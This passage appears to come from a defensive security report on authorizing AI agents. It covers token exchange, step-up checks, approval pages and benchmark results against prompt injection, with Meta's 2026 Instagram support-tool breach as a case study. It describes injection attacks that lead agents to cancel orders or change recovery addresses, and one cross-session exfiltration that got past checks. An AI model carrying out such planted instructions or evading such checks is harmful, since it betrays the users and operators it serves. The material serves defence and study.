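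The shop has only two hops behind the gateway, so it can practically exchange tokens at each one. A company whose requests cross a dozen services may prefer one transaction token per request, with a fresh exchange just before any operation that changes privileges.

By late August 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on version 11 of the draft and aimed to submit it in December to the IESG, the committee that approves standards. The draft covers a single trust domain. For calls between companies, it refers to a separate draft on chaining identity across domains, which by June had been approved subject to a revision, according to IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*.

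Work specific to agents is at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the agent in the consent request, so that the user would approve a particular agent and the resulting token would record the delegation. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the acting agent to transaction tokens using existing fields. *OAuth Actor Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to state that one party is using another's authorization, but leaves each deployment to decide who may act for whom.

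| Draft | Status |
|---|---|
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group consensus; submission to the IESG planned for December 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's workload identity group, which continues it under a new name |
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | Individual draft; expired in February 2026 |
| Raut | Individual draft of May 2026, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
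| McGuinness | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |

There are many individual drafts, and none has any standing beyond its authors' support. Before the June meeting recorded in IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher used Claude to find 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. At the meeting, Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism than the existing fields for a user and an acting party. The working group's chair replied that documents the group had already adopted would take priority. Pieter Kasselman expected that some of the longer-term work, which involves replacing infrastructure, could take nearly a decade.

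A team building a system now should use RFC 8693, which is finished, and keep the code that reads token fields in one shared library. If a later standard changes how tokens name an agent, the team can update the library without changing every service.

### Acting as the user or as the agent

The tokens in the trace name Ana as the user and a service as the acting party. A token service can also issue a token that names only Ana, which RFC 8693 calls impersonation. Impersonation is convenient for older services that can handle only one identity, but the logs then look as if Ana made the change herself, and the service can't apply the gateway's limits. For customer requests, the shop's tokens should always name both the user and the acting service.

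Some jobs do not act for a user. A job that deletes abandoned shopping baskets acts for the shop, so it should have its own identity, with permission only to delete baskets. If it used an administrator's identity, it would have far more authority than it needs, and its actions would be recorded under the name of someone who never saw them. Carleton (2026) drafted a standard way for agents to obtain authorization on their own behalf, but the draft does not cover access on behalf of a user.

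Carrying a user's authority is harder when the user is absent. Suppose Ana asks on Monday for the shop to cancel her order if it hasn't shipped by Friday. By Friday her access token has expired. The agent could keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens without another sign-in. Tabata expects refresh tokens to matter more as agents keep working after the user has left, and MCP lets clients request them, though a client can't assume it will get one. But a refresh token would let the agent do everything Ana had approved, perhaps for weeks, when it only needs permission to cancel one order.

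The shop can store the instruction instead of the credential:

1. While Ana is signed in, the shop records her name, the operation, the order number, the condition and an end date.
2. On Friday, the scheduler proves its own identity to the token service and refers to that record.
3. The token service confirms that the record exists, that Ana hasn't withdrawn it and that her account is still open.
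4. It issues a two-minute token that names Ana as the user and the scheduler as the acting service, and permits only the cancellation of that order.
5. The order service checks the token as usual, and also checks that the order hasn't shipped.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a similar flow, in which an internal service names the user in a statement it signed itself, or even in an unsigned one. Their draft requires the token service to authenticate the requesting service and check that it is allowed to have the token, but leaves the policy to each deployment. Without a stored record to check, the token service would have to accept the scheduler's choice of user. Anyone who controlled the scheduler could then act as any customer, much as the ServiceNow flaw let a caller become an administrator by supplying an email address.

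Changing a recovery email or a password requires proof from the customer at the time of the change. A stored instruction can't provide that proof, so these changes should not run from one.

The personnel file, which accounts for the last two gaps in the shop's inventory, is also processed with no user present. Short-lived tokens don't suit it because messages may wait in the queue for hours. Instead, the personnel system can sign a record of each approved change, naming the employee, the role, the approving manager and an expiry date. The reporting server only passes the signed record along. Before granting a role, the staff directory checks the signature and date, confirms that the manager may grant that role, and checks that it hasn't already applied the record. Someone who controlled the reporting server could delay or discard approvals but couldn't forge them.

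### Cancelling authority before it expires

The account service can check a signed token on its own, using the token service's public key. This is fast and works even when the token service is down, but it can't detect whether the token has been cancelled since it was signed. Suppose Ana notices something odd at 10:20:30 and signs out everywhere. A service that checked only the signature and expiry of her sign-in token would still accept it until 11:00, 39 and a half minutes later.

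With introspection, the receiver checks with the issuer whether a token is still active. Cancelling a token then takes effect at the next call, unless the receiver reuses an old result. But the issuer has to handle a check for every request in the company, and if it fails, everything that depends on those checks stops.

Exchanging tokens at each hop is a useful compromise. The token service can check for cancellation whenever it issues a new token, as Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest for riskier transactions, and the receiving services can then verify that token offline. In Ana's case, the gateway already had a token that expired at 10:22, so a thief could use it for at most 90 seconds after she signed out, and any exchange attempted after she signed out would fail.

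Cancelling capability tokens takes more planning. Holders can make narrower copies without telling the issuer, so the issuer has no list of them. But every copy of a macaroon keeps the original's identifier, so a service can reject the original and all its copies by checking a list of cancelled identifiers. To cancel only one sub-agent's copy, that copy must carry an extra restriction naming the sub-agent, and the service must check a list of cancelled names.

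Several standards may eventually make such lists easier to share. The Token Status List, a compact format for publishing which tokens are still valid, was in the publication queue according to the IETF's June list. The June list also included individual drafts on revoking an agent's authorization and on tokens that agents can narrow themselves.

The shop can set different policies for different operations. For an order lookup, it can verify the token offline and accept a delay of up to two minutes. Before changing a recovery email, the account service should ask the token service whether Ana's session is still active, and refuse the change if it gets no answer. That check protects Ana only after somebody has reported a problem. If a thief is using her open session and she hasn't noticed, every token in the chain will still be valid.

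## Requiring fresh proof before privileges change

A step-up check can stop a thief who is using Ana's open session. Before the account service makes a change, the check requires something the thief probably doesn't have, such as Ana's fingerprint or security key. It also slows down honest customers, so the shop has to choose where to use it.

### Choosing the actions

Most organisations should require a step-up check for changes to:

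- credentials, such as passwords, keys and second sign-in steps
- recovery details, such as an email address or phone number
- roles
- payment destinations, such as the bank account that receives refunds
- access rules, including the policy service's rules and each service's list of approved callers
- logging.

Logging is on the list although it grants nobody access. An intruder who switches it off first can hide everything that follows.

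*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The gate blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The damage from a privilege change depends mostly on what it lets somebody do next. A new recovery email harms nobody by itself, and an engineer can restore the old one in seconds, but by then an intruder may have read Ana's orders and spent her store credit.

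| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Does it enable further access? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | No | The usual token and ownership checks |
| Change the bank account for refunds | Not once the money has left | No | Fresh proof from the customer |
| Merge two customer accounts | With difficulty, because the records mix | Yes, to the other account's history | Fresh proof from the owner of each account |
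| Change a recovery email, set a password or remove the second sign-in step | The setting, but not what an intruder did with it | Yes, to the whole account | Fresh proof from the customer |
| Create a staff account or grant a staff role | The role, but not what its holder did | Yes, to many customers' accounts | Fresh proof from a manager entitled to grant it |
| Change access rules, or switch off or delete logs | The rules, but not deleted logs | Yes, or it hides such access | Fresh proof from two people |

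The table ranks actions that grant further access above actions that can't be undone. A refund sent to the wrong bank account can't be recovered, but the loss is limited to that refund. Someone wrongly given a staff role can reach every customer the role covers until somebody notices, even though the role is easy to remove.

The engineers should write this ranking into the services that perform the operations, so that the model never decides whether its own call is sensitive. They also have to choose how finely to divide the categories. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

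### Meta's missing comparison

Meta's 2026 Instagram failure involved a password reset, an operation near the top of that ranking. People locked out of their accounts could ask High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted support tool, to email them a password reset link.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug in a separate code path. The system didn't properly check that the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account. When the two differed, it sent the password reset link to the requester's address instead of rejecting the request. Whoever received the link could set a new password.

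The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine, and gives 19 June as the date of the notices to users. Telegram users may have known about the flaw earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that they had discussed it since March.

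#### What the count includes

Meta counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek reports that the same reasoning applies to the national total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, should therefore have said "at most" 20,225 people rather than "at least".

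The total is an upper bound on account takeovers but not on wrongful password resets, because it leaves out people whose accounts the attackers couldn't enter after resetting their passwords.

Two-factor authentication made that difference, because the reset replaced only the password. Meta's letter describes this limit, and Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to reflect it. According to Krebs on Security (2026), even the hackers who published the method said it failed against accounts with two-factor authentication. However, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported on 3 June that the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong had lost a secondary account despite having it switched on. Nobody has confirmed how that happened, and the other reports agree with each other, so the evidence favours Meta's version.

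The protection would have been worthless if the support tool could also have removed the second factor. The shop's account service offers that operation, which needs a check at least as strict as the one for passwords.

#### Persuasion or a missing check

Early press reports said that people had talked a chatbot into handing over accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* relied on hackers' claims and videos, and Krebs on Security wrote that the hackers had tricked the assistant. In its letter, Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was elsewhere.

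The two accounts agree on more than their wording suggests. The attackers made their requests through the assistant, and The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the attackers' video had received the verification code. But the published request was plain and brief, and there is no public evidence that the attackers needed to get past any refusals from the model. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but it couldn't have established from a chat who owned an account. Ordinary code that compared the addresses would have rejected every mismatch, however the attacker phrased the request.

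The evidence therefore suggests that a missing check was the decisive fault. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product and has published neither code nor logs, but its planned fix, which adds that check, is consistent with its account. Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is still too generous. A tool that can send a reset link to an address supplied by a stranger is only as safe as the check behind it, and The Decoder rightly objects that the AI's route had no such fixed safeguard.

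Two weaker signals may have looked like proof. A verification code sent to the new address shows only that the requester can read that mailbox, which a thief can do as easily as the account's owner. Engadget also reported that the assistant seemed to rely on the requester's apparent location, which is easy to fake. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* allows services to use location as a sign of possible fraud, but not as a substitute for an authentication factor.

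#### The repairs

On the day it identified the attacks, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from production and cancelled every reset link the path had generated. It then required the affected accounts to pass a security checkpoint and told their users to reset their passwords through verified channels. Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would fix the comparison at the recovery entry point so that it runs before any reset begins. It also started a review of similar recovery flows across its platforms.

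The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attacks apparently continued after Meta announced a fix on 1 June, so the first days were less orderly than Meta's letter suggests. Android Authority carried a claim from a Telegram channel that Meta had only removed a button and left the endpoints behind it reachable. Removing a button would not have closed the endpoints, but Meta's letter contradicts the claim and nobody has confirmed it.

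### How a service asks for fresh proof

The shop's account service needs a way to signal to the other components that Ana's token is valid but her last sign-in isn't good enough. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), the internet standard RFC 9470, defines one.

Suppose the shop lets customers change their recovery email only if they used a passkey within the last five minutes. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses after the owner unlocks the device. Ana signed in with her password at 10:00 and asks to change her recovery email at 10:20.

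1. The gateway calls the account service with a token for Ana. The token records when and how she last signed in.
2. The account service refuses with a 401 response and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. In the same response, `max_age` gives the longest acceptable time since her last active sign-in, here 300 seconds, and `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of sign-in.
3. The gateway has no browser to show Ana, so it returns the refusal through the runtime to the chat page. The page sends her browser to the shop's sign-in system with both requirements.
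4. Ana uses her passkey at 10:21. The sign-in system issues a new token with the new time and method.
5. The runtime sends the call again with the new token, and the gateway exchanges it for one that the account service will accept.
6. The account service compares the time and method with its rule, then finishes its other checks.

RFC 9470 describes a client calling a service directly, so the shop has to adapt it for calls that pass through other services in between. Its token service must copy the original sign-in time and method into every token it issues in an exchange. If it recorded the time of the exchange instead, old sign-ins would look fresh. Under the standard, renewing a token doesn't change the recorded sign-in time, so an agent can't use a refresh token to pass off an old sign-in as a new one.

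If Ana has no passkey, the sign-in system should return an error rather than a token based on her password. Bertocci and Campbell recommend this because a client could otherwise keep getting tokens that the service refuses.

The standard lets the service decide when to issue a challenge, based on details that the sign-in system may not have. In the RFC's example, an online shop demands stronger proof when a purchase exceeds a threshold. If a service demands high assurance from only a few users, though, the challenge can show an attacker which accounts are worth targeting with phishing messages. The standard allows a service to send the challenge before validating the token, but the shop should validate the token and check ownership first so that strangers can't probe its rules.

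The token from a fresh sign-in proves that Ana was present at 10:21, but not that she agreed to a particular address. If text hidden in a web page had led the model to substitute an attacker's address, Ana would still use her passkey, thinking the request was her own, and the account service would save the attacker's address. The same token would also satisfy the freshness rule for any other sensitive call in the next five minutes.

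### The Model Context Protocol's scope challenge

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has an exchange with a confusingly similar name, the step-up authorization flow. It handles missing permission instead of stale proof:

1. An agent's software calls a tool server with a valid token whose scope doesn't cover the operation.
2. The server responds with a 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes that the operation needs. It should list them all at once, so that the user doesn't go through several rounds for one action.
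3. The client combines those scopes with the ones it requested earlier and asks the authorization server for a token that covers them all. Without this step, the new token might lack permissions that other tools need.
4. The client retries the call. After a few failures it should give up and treat the refusal as permanent.

A client acting for a user should attempt this flow, but one acting on its own behalf, with no user to consult, may stop when its request is refused.

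| | RFC 9470 | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for refusal | The user's last sign-in is too old or too weak | The token doesn't permit the operation |
| Response | 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` | 403, `insufficient_scope` |
| What the service specifies | Maximum age and kinds of sign-in | Scopes |
| What the new token adds | Evidence of a suitable sign-in | Wider permission |

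WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) explains why the difference matters for agents. A customer grants scopes once, when connecting the agent, which may then work for days. If the token already includes the right scope, the server never issues a scope challenge, however long ago the customer signed in. WorkOS also warns against responding to a demand for fresh proof by requesting wider scopes, since the agent would gain privileges just when it seemed that no human was watching.

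The Model Context Protocol has no standard message for requesting a fresh sign-in. Its *Authorization* specification lists the standards it builds on, and RFC 9470, which defines such a message, isn't among them. WorkOS sells a sign-in product that fills this gap.

A tool server can work around the gap with URL mode elicitation, which pauses a tool call and sends the user to a web page that the agent's software can't inspect. The server must check who opens the page. Otherwise Ben could start a request and send Ana the link to complete it for him. WorkOS cautions that the specification forbids servers from using this feature in place of ordinary authorization, so the page should only collect a confirmation from someone who already has permission.

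### How strong the proof should be

RFC 9470 lets a service specify the kind of sign-in it requires but doesn't rank the kinds. A team can rank them using the three authentication assurance levels (AALs) in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), the current edition of NIST's SP 800-63B.

| Level | What the person proves | Resistance to phishing | Longest session before signing in again |
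|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Control of at least one authenticator, such as a password | Not required | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | Two different factors, such as a password and a device | The service must offer a resistant option | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (recommended) |
| AAL3 | A private key that can't leave its device, plus a second factor | Required | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

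Phishing resistance is especially useful with a support agent. Ana can type a six-digit code into a fake website, or into the chat if a manipulated agent asks for it. She can't do that with a passkey, which works only at the shop's genuine web address. NIST also recommends authentication intent at AAL2 and requires it at AAL3. This means the person takes a deliberate step, such as touching a security key, so malicious software on the laptop can't authenticate without their knowledge.

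The session limits apply to ordinary use and are far too long for a step-up check, because a thief at an open laptop could act for hours within the AAL2 limit. The shop chose its own stricter limit of five minutes.

The shop should require AAL2 from customers who change recovery details, with a passkey if they have one. Managers who grant staff roles should meet AAL3. AAL3 rules out passkeys that sync between devices, because syncing requires an exportable private key, so each manager needs something like a hardware security key.

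NIST also requires anyone adding a new way to sign in to first authenticate at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which the new method will work, whichever is lower. Someone who has stolen only Ana's password therefore can't add their own passkey to her account if it already uses two factors. If the account has only a password, that password is enough to meet the requirement, and the shop has to rely on notices and delays.

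NIST requires a service to send a confirmation code to a new recovery address before accepting it. This catches typing errors and stops Ana from registering a mailbox she can't read. As Meta's failure showed, the service must also verify that she owns the account.

After a recovery email changes, the shop's mail service currently sends the notice to whatever address it is given. If that is only the new address, the notice goes to the thief. NIST's guidelines call for sending notices about events such as account recovery to every notification address on the account except postal ones, with instructions for objecting. (Some recovery cases also require a postal notice.) The shop should do the same when a recovery email changes, and include the old address.

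#### Customers who can't sign in

A customer who has lost every way of signing in has no token, so there is nothing to step up. Here the recovery process itself has to establish ownership, as in Meta's case. For an account whose holder never proved a legal identity, which covers nearly all of the shop's customers, NIST accepts:

- a recovery code that the customer saved earlier
- a code sent to a recovery address already on the account
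- a code sent to a trusted contact whom the customer named earlier.

The agent can start this process, but it shouldn't handle the address. If the recovery tool accepts only an account name and looks up the address in the account record, developers don't need to remember to add a check for an address supplied by the requester.

### What makes an approval valid

The shop also needs an approval, a signed record that a particular person agreed to a particular action, because a fresh sign-in doesn't show which change the person wanted.

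An approval request has to reach the person entitled to decide. Requests to change a recovery email go to the account's owner, identified by the verified token and never by a name the model supplies. Requests for a staff role go to a manager with authority over that role, other than the person receiving it. The account service should finish its ownership check before anyone receives a request. Otherwise, Ben could send Ana repeated requests about her account until she accepted one.

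Ana has to answer through a channel that the agent doesn't control. A "yes" in the chat doesn't prove that she agreed, because the model may have misread it or the thief may have typed it, as the impersonator could with ServiceNow's example agent. The shop therefore sends her to a page on its own website, outside the chat, where she confirms with her passkey.

The page must show the exact action, and ordinary code must write the text from the values in the pending call. A summary written by the model could omit or misstate the new address, by mistake or because of planted instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of permission prompts, described each action to its participants without recommending approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on software practitioners' experience with agents, proposes that prompts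 also show whether the user can undo the action.

Even an exact description may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A new recovery email looks harmless on its own, but less so if someone removed the account's second sign-in step ten minutes earlier. The shop's page therefore lists other recent security changes to the account.

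Ana's approval would look like this:

```
APPROVAL 5528, signed by the shop's sign-in system
    approver:         Ana, by passkey at 10:21:10
    operation:        change recovery email
    account:          Ana's account
    new address:      ana@newmail.example
    valid until:      10:23:10
```

The account service, which makes the change, must verify the approval itself:

```
ACCOUNT SERVICE, before a change that needs approval:
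    refuse if the signature is not from the sign-in system
    refuse if the approver may not approve this operation on this account
    refuse if the approver's sign-in was too old or too weak
    refuse if the operation, account or new address differs from the call
    refuse if the approval has expired
    in a single database transaction:
        refuse if this approval number has already been used
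        mark the number as used
        make the change
```

The fourth refusal matters most for an agent. WorkOS says that without it, an agent could request approval for something harmless and use it for something else. Google's agent kit has a similar gap. When the arguments are long, such as a file of a thousand role changes, the approval can instead contain a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The page still has to show the person what the file contains.

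The short expiry stops the agent from using an approval after Ana has left or changed her mind, and the number stops it from using the same approval twice. The check and the change run in one transaction so that two copies of the call that arrive together can't both succeed.

None of this protects Ana from a fraudster who phones her and talks her through the approval. The page can display a warning, and the shop can delay the change.

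### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts stop reading them. Suppose the shop's agents perform 10,000 actions a day, of which 2 percent are on the sensitive list:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200 prompts a day

| | Prompt for every action | Prompt for sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 10,000 | 200 |
| Time at 20 seconds each | 56 hours | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Time at 2 minutes each | 333 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
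| Share of prompts that are fraudulent, if there are two frauds a day and both are on the list | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |

Two minutes is a reasonable time to read a request and check the account's recent history. At that pace, one reviewer could carefully handle 200 prompts in most of a working day, but would approve 99 requests for each one worth stopping, and would still be likely to start approving out of habit.

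The shop can do much better by sending each prompt to the person it concerns. If 190 of the 200 prompts are for customers changing their own details, they go to up to 190 different people, who will rarely see more than one. Staff receive the remaining ten, which take 20 minutes in all.

A fixed list of operations also avoids false alarms. If the shop instead used a model to identify sensitive actions, and the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 9,800 ordinary ones, that would add 490 prompts. The total would rise to 690 prompts, 71 percent of them unnecessary.

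Evidence from coding agents suggests that these numbers matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. The study collected only failures, so it can't show how often review prevents harm.

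Better prompts would help with the second problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in working products consist of a raw command on one line. It also warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do. The button makes sense for order lookups, but the shop shouldn't offer it for anything on the sensitive list.

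The shop also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish their work. Refusals also caused trouble for one of its interviewees. After several of them, the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The shop's account service should record Ana's refusal and block the same change by any route until she starts a new request herself.

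### Delays, second approvers and unanswered requests

A delay gives the real owner time to object when the available proof is weak. If a customer has only a password, the shop could hold a new recovery email for 72 hours, notify every address on the account and let any of them cancel the change. NIST expects that account recovery may involve extended waits. However, honest customers have to wait too, and a thief who controls the old mailbox can cancel the owner's attempt to replace it. A less disruptive version accepts the new address immediately for ordinary messages but blocks password resets to it for three days.

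Second approvers suit the few actions that affect everybody, such as changing access rules or deleting logs. If each reviewer misses one bad request in five, and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request only one time in 25:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Independence is hard to achieve. A second approver who sees that a respected colleague has already agreed may hardly read the request, and the true figure then stays close to one in five. The approval page should hide the first decision until the second person has answered. The requester can't be either approver. Another AI model can't be one either, because text that misled the first model may also mislead the second.

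An approval request should expire if nobody is available to answer it. If unanswered requests were approved by default, an attacker could gain privileges by asking when nobody is on duty. An organization that regularly needs urgent approvals should name several approvers and put them on a rota, instead of letting the agent proceed after a timeout.

Emergencies more often call for removing access than granting it, so the rules should make removal easier. After signing in again, a single person on duty should be able to suspend a staff account or cancel an agent's credentials at any hour. If that was a mistake, a colleague can restore access in the morning through the normal approval process.

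## What per-hop checks stop, what they miss and what they cost

None of the shop's new checks depends on the model behaving well. Three research systems from 2026 follow the same principle, and their tests give some idea of how well it works when an attacker controls the model's choices.

### Three systems that enforce authority outside the model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume an attacker who writes all of the model's output and can also steal tokens or take over a sub-agent, but can't break into the token service or fake a workload identity. The paper's broker, a program between the agents and their tools, works much like the shop's design. It exchanges the token for a narrower one at each hop, ties the new token to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call.

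The researchers compared the broker with a runtime they wrote to imitate common practice, in which every sub-agent gets the same broad bearer token and the model decides what is allowed. Four attacks worked against the runtime but failed against the broker: misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and exploiting a compromised sub-agent. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions under the broker, compared with all 8,100 under the shared token.

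This is weak evidence about real attacks. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote both the attacks and the systems, so they tested only what they had thought of. They used no live model and didn't measure how many legitimate tasks failed. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the code. Their most useful result may be an attack that succeeded. Someone who could present the victim's workload identity could use the victim's stolen token, so binding a token to an identity protects it only as well as the system checks that identity.

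*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tests its checks on public benchmarks and live models. The attacker controls text that the model reads and can make it propose any tool call, but can't bypass the checks. The model must declare a purpose for each call. If the policy allows the call, AgentCap issues a short-lived signed token for one action on one resource. AgentCap also tracks where sensitive values came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the recipient's name appeared only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent read, but allows it if the user supplied the name.

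On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, AgentCap cut the rate of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 planted-text attacks, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% on GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero on GPT-5.4. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze their policies before testing but wrote them knowing the benchmark's user tasks, an advantage that a company using AgentCap wouldn't have. AgentCap also blocked every attack in five scenarios that they wrote themselves, which shows that its mechanisms work as designed but not how well they would stop other people's attacks.

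Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assumes that an attacker fully controls one component, such as a sub-agent. Each action has to pass six checks, including one against the session's history. The history check can stop an agent that has read confidential files from sending anything outside the company, even though it has permission to do both. To test the checks independently of the model, Muruaga inserted the AgentDojo benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate call. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the checks, depending on the type of task, and in none with them. The success rate of attacks that deleted things fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.

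On the InjecAgent benchmark, the checks stopped all 544 attempts at data theft, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded. One of the 23 adaptive attacks Muruaga designed got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history covers only a single session.

| | Broker | AgentCap | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | All model output, and stolen tokens | Text that the model reads | One whole component |
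| Comparison | The researchers' own runtime | The same agents without AgentCap, and Progent | The same agents without the checks, and Progent |
| Attacks that still succeeded | None of 4 threats or 11 design attacks | 0% to 8.6% | 0% of data thefts; 60.4% of single-action attacks on InjecAgent |
| Loss of legitimate tasks | Not measured | 2.0 to 7.2 points | 8.6 points with simulated human approval, 13.9 without |
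| Added delay | 0.0026 ms per decision | Under 0.2 ms per check | 0.24 ms or less in 99% of decisions |

The task losses aren't directly comparable, because AgentCap's were measured on ordinary tasks and Bounded Agents' on tasks under attack. Both studies also tested Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls with written policies. When a model generated Progent's policies, agents using Progent finished 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap. With policies written by people, Progent did about as well as Bounded Agents in banking and office tasks, and neither system let any attack through. Policy quality may therefore matter more than the choice of system.

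### What correct checks still allow

An action can be harmful even when its token is genuine, narrowly scoped and recently issued. Suppose Ana asks the agent about a late parcel, and text hidden in a seller's message makes the agent cancel her order. She has the right to cancel it and the gateway is allowed to cancel orders for her, so every hop correctly accepts the call. *AIP* (2026), which describes an identity protocol for agents, lists misuse within the granted scope and collusion between agents within their scopes as problems it doesn't address.

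AgentCap's check on the source of a value helps when the harm depends on that value, such as an attacker's email address. It doesn't help with the cancelled order, because the order number is Ana's own. It can also miss a bad value if the policy doesn't protect that argument or nobody has marked the field as untrusted, which is how some attacks still worked on GPT-4o. If Ana pasted a fraudster's email into the chat, a policy that trusted her messages would treat the address in it as coming from her. For serious actions, the shop's approval page is a better defence because it shows Ana the exact change.

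#### Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden result

When someone changes an account's recovery email and then its bank account for refunds, it may be the owner making two legitimate changes, or a thief taking over the account to empty it. Each service checks only its own call, so the sequence goes unnoticed. The shop could refuse to change the bank account for three days after a change of recovery email.

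Rules like this work well if they are complete. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent policy, successful data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. The shop should keep the history by customer instead of by session, so a thief can't avoid the rule by opening a second chat. The history also has to cover every agent and route, and two calls that arrive together must not both pass before either is recorded. A longer history will also stop more honest customers.

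Limits on amounts are simpler, and they cap the damage even if nobody predicted the attack. But the spending limit in *AIP* applies to each token separately, so ten tokens that each allow a $50 refund allow $500 in total. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total for each customer. An attacker can also still choose the most damaging actions within the limit.

#### A compromised token issuer

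All three research systems depend on the token issuer being secure. An intruder who could use the shop's signing key could forge a sign-in token for Ana and enter through the ordinary chat page. Every later hop would then receive a valid token from the right service. Mutual TLS wouldn't help, because the real gateway would be making the call.

The shop's sign-in system also signs approvals, so the same intruder could forge Ana's consent. To prevent this, the account service could itself verify a signature from Ana's passkey, using a public key it stores and a challenge computed from the account and the new address. The sign-in system can't produce that signature without her device. The sign-in system must also be unable to replace the stored key, or the intruder could register their own.

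A hardware module can prevent an intruder from copying the signing key, but an intruder who controls the token service can still use the module to sign tokens. The services can also compare the tokens they accept with the issuer's log. A token missing from the log suggests forgery, but the intruder may already have done damage by the time it is found.

#### A wrong policy

A check that reliably enforces rules will also enforce bad ones. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system that changes cloud infrastructure only when a request matches a signed certificate, and acknowledges that the system will carry out a harmful action if the certificate wrongly allows it.

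Software can find some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. AgentCap's analyser found that one policy would never let any agent delete a customer, because the delete permission required a second permission that another rule excluded. The analyser can find contradictions and dangerous combinations that the engineers have described, but it can't detect that marketing should never have had access to home addresses. Someone who didn't write the rules should list the outcomes the rules must prevent.

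### A latency budget for four hops

Suppose Ana asks where her parcel is. Her request takes four hops, from the chat page to the runtime, the gateway, the order service and a delivery service. Each receiver checks the call locally. The gateway and the order service each exchange a token and make one policy query. The change to her recovery email also takes four hops, but it needs a check that her session is still active and a record that prevents replay.

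The times below are medians from *Sovereign Execution Broker*, whose prototype ran on Amazon's cloud. The budget uses the paper's time for Kubernetes token requests to estimate both the token exchange and the session check, and its time for a combined policy and revocation check to estimate the policy query.

| Step | Time each | Order lookup, nothing cached | Order lookup, cached | Recovery email change |
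|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the token and match the request, at four hops | 0.25 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Exchange a token, twice | 12.1 ms | 24.2 ms | 0 | 24.2 ms |
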